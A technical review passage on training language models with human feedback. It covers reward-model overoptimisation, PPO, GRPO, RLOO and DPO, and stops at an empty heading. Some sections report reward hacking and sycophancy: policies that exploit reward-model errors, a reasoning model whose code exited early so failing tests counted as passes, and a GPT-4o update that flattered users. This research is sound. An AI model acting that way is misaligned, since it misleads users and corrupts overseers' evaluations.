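Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with larger models and closer supervision of their labellers. They kept only posts whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

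The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better again. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries people wrote of their own posts. It improved most on coverage, which is how much of a post's important information the summary includes.

Longer summaries can cover more, and the feedback models wrote longer ones. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which policies had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the preference at equal length. The feedback models' win rates fell by about five points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Copying did not return, as the larger feedback model's summaries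 had a 46% overlap with the posts on a measure of shared word pairs, slightly less than the supervised model's.

The training also carried over to news articles, which the feedback models had not been trained to summarise. The larger feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.4 scored by a model fine-tuned on news summaries, and its summaries were little more than half as long.

These gains took thousands of hours of labelling and, for the larger model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. The researchers could not afford to have labellers spend the same time writing good summaries for supervised training, so the experiment does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

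In Huang and colleagues' open reproduction, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, quality again rose with model size, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### From summaries to general requests

InstructGPT extended the method to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose requests had not been in the training data. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Other labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

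Those comparisons include the gains from supervised fine-tuning, so they overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, which is better evidence of what the reward model and PPO added.

The same caution applies to made-up facts. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time, but this comparison does not show which stage of training helped. Results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, are available for each stage. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for the largest GPT-3, 27% for the supervised model and 75% after PPO. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment"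 unless they were certain, the PPO model's share fell to 59% because it avoided many of the questions, although 94% of its answers were true.

Some new faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had asked labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The models also followed instructions they should not have. They wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but more than GPT-3 when it asked for offensive text.

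The losses on standard tests that led OpenAI to mix in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) were sometimes large. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
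| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses and had little effect on labellers' preferences. The benefit shrank with longer training. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's.

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for some of the losses. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so most of the decline appeared in a model trained without reinforcement learning. The comparison is approximate because PPO started from a different supervised model, trained with fewer passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

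All this cost little compared with pretraining. The largest PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, and pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640.

Researchers at Anthropic led by Yuntao Bai reported similar work a month after InstructGPT, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also used PPO, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their small models did worse on standard tests after training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt gave no examples, and about as well when it did. Training on human feedback therefore does not necessarily reduce a model's abilities.

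### When the score kept rising and quality fell

All of these results come from policies whose optimisation stopped at a sensible point. Stiennon and colleagues also tested policies optimised further. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labellers to compare the summaries with those written by the original posters. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model kept predicting improvement while labellers liked the summaries less and less, until its predictions were anti-correlated with their preferences.

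The most heavily optimised policy summarised a post about a broken refrigerator as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts, including ones about a girlfriend and a gymnastics hobby, also contained complaints of stubbornness, three question marks in the middle and usually a plea for help at the end. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, which may partly explain why they scored well.

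This policy's KL divergence from the supervised model was about 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies behind the main results. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is an average log-ratio of about 5 per token, which means the policy typically made each token it wrote more than 100 times as likely as the supervised model did. Its summaries were therefore unlike anything the reward model had been trained to score.

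Even at the main settings, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on only 62% of pairs of responses from the finished policy of the same size, compared with 71% of pairs from a small supervised model. Labellers also agreed with one another less often on the finished policy's pairs (60%, compared with 69%), so the responses in those pairs were harder to rank.

### Measuring overoptimisation with an artificial judge

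Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where human judges stop finding the responses better. Mapping it precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, treating its score as true quality by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised 1.2-billion-parameter policies against each proxy, mostly with no KL penalty, and measured how the gold score changed.

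They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n responses from an unchanged policy. The gold score rose and then fell under both. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted well:

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)
Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

R is the gain in gold score, α describes how fast it rises at first, and β describes how fast the gains shrink. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for PPO cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

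Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

PPO: d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β d*
Best-of-n: d* = α / 2β, with a gain of α² / 4β

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while a single α fitted PPO at every proxy size. Because β sits in an exponent, a small reduction in it moves the peak considerably. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves PPO's peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 41 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.2. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the gain peaks, and the peak is higher. The PPO formula also implies that the gain falls to zero when d reaches e times its best value, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence.

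More comparisons also helped, though no equally simple formula described by how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

In these experiments, the larger policy did not find the reward model's weaknesses sooner than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes and warned that much more capable models might manipulate a reward model in ways that break this pattern.

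### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the score cannot explain the decline. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above the mean in true quality, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but more optimisation always brings some real improvement.

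Gao and colleagues blamed the decline mainly on responses that differ from those the reward model learned from. If the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may give a very long answer a high score, even though extra length stopped helping at a much shorter length. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates.

The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so their experiment could not detect a difference between what labels reward and what people really want. Ziegler and colleagues' copied summaries are an example of that difference. The gold model may also make some of the same errors as the smaller models, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

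### How much of this is due to PPO

The decline also occurs with best-of-n sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning, so PPO cannot be the cause. Stiennon and colleagues reported, without showing the data, that labellers found summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally good at the same average reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, although PPO had a larger gap between the two scores at first and reached a higher peak gold score. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same rise and fall, according to work cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

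PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the original policy than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the original policy, and its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and some of the movement may be unrelated to the reward. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be mild for PPO but extreme for best-of-n.

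The successes are even weaker evidence about PPO itself, because none of the three OpenAI projects compared it with another reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same reward model. Their win rates support the combination of preference comparisons, a reward model and some capable optimiser, but a simpler optimiser might have done as well.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

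Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model in which the true quality of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about any other. So the most a policy can do is choose the best of the responses it knows about, and the best of m such draws is only about σ√(2 log m) better than average. The KL divergence K limits the gain in the same way, and the two limits combine:

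gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 3.9σ with 100,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so ten times the labelling raises the limit by 14%. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches 7.6, so the researchers recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

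The theorem gives an upper bound on quality but does not explain why quality falls. Policies that come close to the bound use the best possible estimate of each response's quality, so extra divergence neither improves nor worsens their responses. Real reward models have systematic errors, so diverging too far makes responses worse.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. With noise-free labels, the best gold score that each proxy reached closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. Log M itself fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two could not be distinguished. When random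 noise changed about a third of the labels, the pattern remained, with a slightly looser fit.

The researchers added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their results don't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of covering more prompts. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so nobody has yet checked the law against PPO.

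### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A model trained on a wrong score can also reach the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, at the start of May.

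According to that account, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

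This failure differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured, in which the policy exploited a proxy's errors in approximating a fixed standard. The new signal may have accurately recorded what people liked when they clicked, so a better reward model for thumbs-up ratings might have made the flattery worse. The trial with users could not expose the problem because it relied on much the same judgement. OpenAI did not say which reinforcement-learning algorithm it had used or publish measurements of each change's effect, so the case provides evidence about the choice of rewards but little about PPO.

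### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Fresh comparisons.** Ziegler and colleagues tested whether repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses helped, with 60,000 labels in each condition. Labellers preferred the policy with the retrained reward model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks. The gains may be partly luck, because the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs. Constant labelling also made label quality hard to control, which is one reason they missed the copying. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

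Bai and his colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. In their controlled test, which held the amount of data constant, people preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on newer models' responses.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes:

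R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

This equals k times the gain from a single stage of length d/k, so four rounds would make the best possible gain four times as large. That is hard to believe, and the researchers said the result could hold only up to some number of rounds. The result, which they did not test, assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances simply add.

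When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at each distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. The researchers cautioned that this might depend heavily on their settings. The result fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with a very strong one. A penalty can keep a policy from moving past the point where its gold score is highest, but in these experiments it did not appear to raise that highest score.

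**Ensembles.** Reward models may make different mistakes, so a policy is less likely to exploit errors in all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with 25% of the labels wrong. They scored each response by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the average score, lowered when the models disagreed. Both methods almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

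Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, the members sometimes shared an error, and policies exploited it. For example, if labellers reward copying, all the members trained on their choices would presumably reward it too.

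**Verifiable rewards** avoid a reward model's errors, but the check on the answer can have its own errors. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described a reasoning model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to make its code exit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as a pass. Engineers can fix a faulty test once they notice it. There is usually no test for a summary or a piece of advice, so the score still has to come from somebody's judgement.

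## The case for treating the whole response as one action

OpenAI's early projects never compared PPO with a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same reward model, so their results could not show whether language models need a value model. From 2023 onwards, several groups argued that a value model is unnecessary. In their view, the complete response to a prompt is one action, for which the policy receives one reward. Ouyang and colleagues had already called InstructGPT's task a bandit environment.

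### Why one action might be enough

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) considered PPO needlessly complicated for language models because it does not exploit three properties of RLHF. Generating another response is quick, adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, and one reward arrives at the end. The computer game StarCraft II, a typical problem for general reinforcement-learning methods, lacks these properties, since simulating a match is slow, the same action can lead to different outcomes, and rewards arrive throughout the match.

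In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) also argued that reducing gradient noise with a value model is not worth the added bias when the policy is a fine-tuned language model. Value models became popular because policies that start from random parameters have very noisy gradients, and a few bad updates can ruin them. A fine-tuned language model already writes well, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few of the tens of thousands of tokens available, so the researchers expected only modest noise.

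A value model also takes up memory. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the value model, with its gradients and optimiser state, took 46% of the GPU memory, while the reward model took 4%. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that it may be hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

In its 2025 report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI argued against using even a perfect value model. If a model takes a wrong step, notices the mistake and still reaches the right answer, a perfect value model would penalise the wrong step because it lowered the chance of success. Moonshot wanted its model to learn from the whole episode of trial and error, so it rewarded every token of any response that ended correctly.

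Defenders of PPO reply that a single reward at the end does not make all actions equally important, just as one blunder can decide a chess game that has only one result. They add that although adding a token has no random consequences, the policy still samples every later token, so the expected reward keeps changing as the response grows. Shan and colleagues argue that giving every token the same credit may limit how good a policy can become, especially in long reasoning and agent tasks.

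A fluent model's reward can still be noisy. If the model solves a problem half the time, its 0-or-1 reward has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, however few tokens are plausible at each step. The value model can be much smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model, which limits the memory saved by dropping it. Generating another response takes little compute only when responses are short. For reasoning models that write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, Lambert describes generation as the main bottleneck in training.

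Moonshot's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what the policy should learn, not how noisy the gradient is. Still, an exact value model penalises a wrong step only by the amount it lowers the expected reward. If the policy nearly always recovers, the penalty is close to zero, and the step that repairs the mistake receives a matching bonus.

### What PPO becomes when λ = 1

The two positions are close mathematically. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, generalised advantage estimation reduces to the reward minus the value model's prediction:

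Âₜ = R(x, y) − V(sₜ)

Replacing the prediction at each token with one number for the whole prompt, b(x), gives every token the same advantage:

Â = R(x, y) − b(x)

If the whole response is treated as one action, the gradient estimate is (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x), which is REINFORCE. With λ = 1, the per-token version has the same average gradient because both versions subtract a valid baseline, so the choice between them is about noise and computing resources. A smaller λ can also bias the per-token estimate.

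A KL penalty reintroduces a small difference. In PPO, each token's return includes only the penalties from that token onwards, whereas a single-action method that subtracts the whole penalty from the reward applies all of it to every token.

*SPPO* tests the substitution directly. Its method keeps a value model but has it read only the prompt and predict the chance of success, then gives all tokens the same advantage. The comparison was with standard PPO at λ = 1, without a KL penalty, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, over five tests:

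| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, a prediction at every token | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| SPPO, one prediction per prompt | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |

PPO's value model used a different loss function from SPPO's, but switching it to SPPO's loss did not stop PPO's performance from deteriorating. For the larger policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter value model worked as well as a 7-billion-parameter one, with an average of 58.6, and cut memory use by 12.8%. SPPO reached GRPO's best result 5.9 times as fast because it needed only one response per prompt.

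This is good evidence against the value model trained in those PPO runs, but weaker evidence against predicting value at every token, because exact predictions at every token would give less noisy gradients than one exact prediction per prompt. *SPPO* also criticises PPO because its advantages vanish near the end of a correct solution, once the value model predicts that the solution is correct. Exact predictions would also make the advantages vanish, and they should, because the remaining tokens hardly affect the result by then.

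### Three ways to choose the baseline

Without a value model, the baseline b(x) must be estimated another way. The simplest choice is a moving average of all recent rewards, but this ignores differences between prompts. Hard prompts then get mostly negative advantages and easy prompts mostly positive ones, whichever responses the policy generates.

**REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** draws several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the others. Because the baseline leaves out the response's own reward, it does not bias the gradient. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) proposed this baseline in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* and used a version of it to train a model that plans routes for the travelling salesman problem. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

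**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, from *DeepSeekMath*, also draws a group of responses. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group average and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

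| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Including a response's own reward in the average makes little difference. For a group of G responses, Lambert shows that the RLOO advantage is G/(G − 1) times the difference between the reward and the group average. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 4/3 ≈ 0.67. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a change in the learning rate can cancel it. The important difference between the two methods is therefore the division by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt.

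**ReMax** uses the score of one extra response as the baseline. The policy generates this response greedily, taking the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. If the greedy response to the example prompt scores 1, the two successes get an advantage of 0 and the two failures get −1. If it scores 0, the successes get +1 and the failures get 0. The greedy response does not depend on the sampled responses, so the average gradient is again unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast. It also removed at least four settings that need tuning, including λ and the clipping range.

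A small group gives a noisy baseline. When half the responses succeed, the average squared weight on a token is 0.25 with an exact baseline for the prompt, 0.33 with RLOO and four responses, 0.27 with RLOO and sixteen, and 0.5 with ReMax. RLOO and GRPO produce no gradient from a group in which all rewards are equal. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only failures, and the computation used to generate them is wasted. Defenders of value models cite this as a reason to use one despite its overhead, since a good value model needs no group.

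### What GRPO keeps from PPO

GRPO drops the value model but keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping, so it can take several gradient steps on a batch. It also moves the KL penalty. Instead of deducting it from the reward, GRPO adds a separate penalty to the objective at each token:

π_ref / π − log( π_ref / π ) − 1

This is never negative, and its average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence. Keeping it separate means the advantages depend only on how the rewards compare.

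In *DeepSeekMath*'s main run, a 7-billion-parameter policy generated 64 responses to each question and was updated with one gradient step per batch. Every ratio was therefore 1, so clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a learned reward model, although GRPO later became best known for training with verifiable rewards. After training, the model solved 51.7% of the competition problems in MATH and 88.2% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. The paper compared GRPO with methods that fine-tune on the policy's best responses, but not with PPO, so its experiments do not show the effect of removing the value model.

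Later methods take the single-action view further. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, because their product would be very noisy. The reward applies to the whole response, so the correction for an outdated policy does too. According to Lambert, GSPO was developed through work on training very large models, in which single-token ratios were unstable.

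### Criticisms of GRPO's normalisation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems with the original GRPO objective. The first is that it averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore puts a weight of −0.01 on each token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. This favours long wrong answers and short right ones.

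DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning, wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may have come from averaging over the response's length. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead. This stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and did not make the model less accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME competition after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

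The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a supervised method trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on right answers, which supports the idea that penalties for wrong answers cause the growth. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the pressures from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, which clips many more tokens. Both findings could be true, since wrong answers can grow longer while the average length changes little. The fault also occurs in methods with a value model. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all the popular open-source versions of PPO they examined, some older than GRPO.

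The other problem is the division by the standard deviation. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a large group has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed:

| Chance of success | Advantage of a right answer, undivided | Average size of advantage, undivided | Advantage of a right answer, GRPO | Average size of advantage, GRPO |
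|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the policy solves half the time, but it reduces the weight of the others less than the plain policy gradient does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than prompts solved half the time, which is true of the rare response in a group but not on average.

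*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO also has a difficulty bias, because it weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. But this weight follows from maximising the average reward, so it is a bias only if one wants to maximise something else. GRPO maximises a different objective because it divides by the standard deviation. In large groups, and ignoring clipping, this makes a one-percentage-point gain in success rate count about five times as much on a problem solved 1% of the time as on one solved half the time. Lambert points out that this can be an advantage, because the model may learn the most from the hardest problems, where only a few attempts succeed.

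With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards carries the same risk as the advantage normalisation that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* criticises. If the responses in a group are about equally good, the division magnifies small reward differences that may be only reward-model error. It could help when those differences are real, because low reward variance slows training.

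### PPO against REINFORCE on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the comparison that the OpenAI projects had not run. They used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with two base models, Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each task, they used the same reward model to train with every reinforcement-learning method. GPT-4 then compared the responses to 1,000 test prompts with the human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in the dialogue dataset.

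These are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
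| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but that comparison mixes several changes, which the lower rows help to separate. Replacing the value model with a moving average changed the result by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first two differences could easily be chance. The value model gave no visible benefit over the moving average, which is a very crude baseline.

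The larger gap, 2.8 to 20.3 points, is between PPO and the version with λ = 1 and no clipping, which still has a value model. Clipping is unlikely to be the cause, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it made little difference in separate tests. Reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This fits the theory that an inaccurate value model does harm mainly by introducing bias, which setting λ = 1 removes.

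PPO's worst result also suggests that something went wrong in training. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the policy gradient with a value model and about 60 for RLOO. Yuan and colleagues later found that a badly initialised value model can make a policy write much shorter solutions, which may have happened here. A defender of PPO can reasonably argue that the study tested a poor version of it. Ahmadian and colleagues could reply that being so easy to set up badly is a real disadvantage of the algorithm.

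The study has other limits. It used no human judges in its final comparison, it chose the checkpoint with the highest test reward for each method, and it did not examine overoptimisation, which may matter more for the methods that raise the score fastest. Its responses were also short, so it provides little evidence about tasks in which a single step among thousands decides the outcome.

### What published training reports name

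Developers of large open models have mostly chosen methods without a value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO in general post-training, which covered human preferences as well as mathematics. It drops the value model for the usual reason, that such a model is typically as large as the policy. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used GRPO in 2025, and Mistral's Magistral used a modified version. MiniMax trained its M1 model with a related method, CISPO, which limits the weight of a token whose probability has changed a lot but never removes its gradient. Zhipu's 2026 report on GLM-5 also describes a method built on GRPO.

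There are exceptions, such as ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, whose 2025 report names both VAPO, which has a value model, and DAPO, a GRPO variant without one. But even Shan and colleagues, who want to bring value models back, wrote in April 2026 that PPO-style methods had fallen out of favour.

Leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with PPO, but stated in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that it was withholding the training method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now usually say only that they trained their main models using reinforcement learning with human or automated feedback. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies still train value models.

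This record shows that methods without a value model work at the largest publicly documented scale. The reports rarely compare them with a well-tuned PPO, so it is unclear whether they produce better models. Developers may prefer GRPO simply because it is easier to run.

### Removing the sampling and the reward model as well

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, simplifies training further. It learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, without drawing new responses or training a separate reward model. Its loss comes from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

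π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

So any policy is the best policy for some reward, and the formula says which. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

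−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Training the policy on this loss amounts to fitting a reward model whose scores are β times the log-ratios. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted chance that people prefer y_w is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l. The difference between the log-ratios is then 1.39, the predicted chance rises to 53%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. For the predicted chance to reach 73%, the difference must reach 10. That multiplies the odds of y_w over y_l by about 22,000, but if each response has 100 tokens, the log-probability of each token only has to change by 0.05 on average.

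DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no text during training. Like RLOO, it treats each response as a unit, because the loss depends only on the total log-probabilities of the two responses.

The derivation guarantees the same optimum as RLHF only if there are enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response. Real datasets cover very few responses, and the loss constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. A difference of 10 can mean +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one, or −5 and −15. In the second case, the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

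Xu and colleagues made this objection in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They proved that, for a given set of comparisons, every policy that ideal KL-penalised training with a reward model can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but not the reverse. Some policies that minimise the DPO loss put most of their probability on responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce. PPO would expose such a shift because it samples responses from the current policy, scores them and applies the KL penalty to them. This protection depends on the accuracy of the reward model, which may overrate unfamiliar responses.

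### DPO compared with PPO

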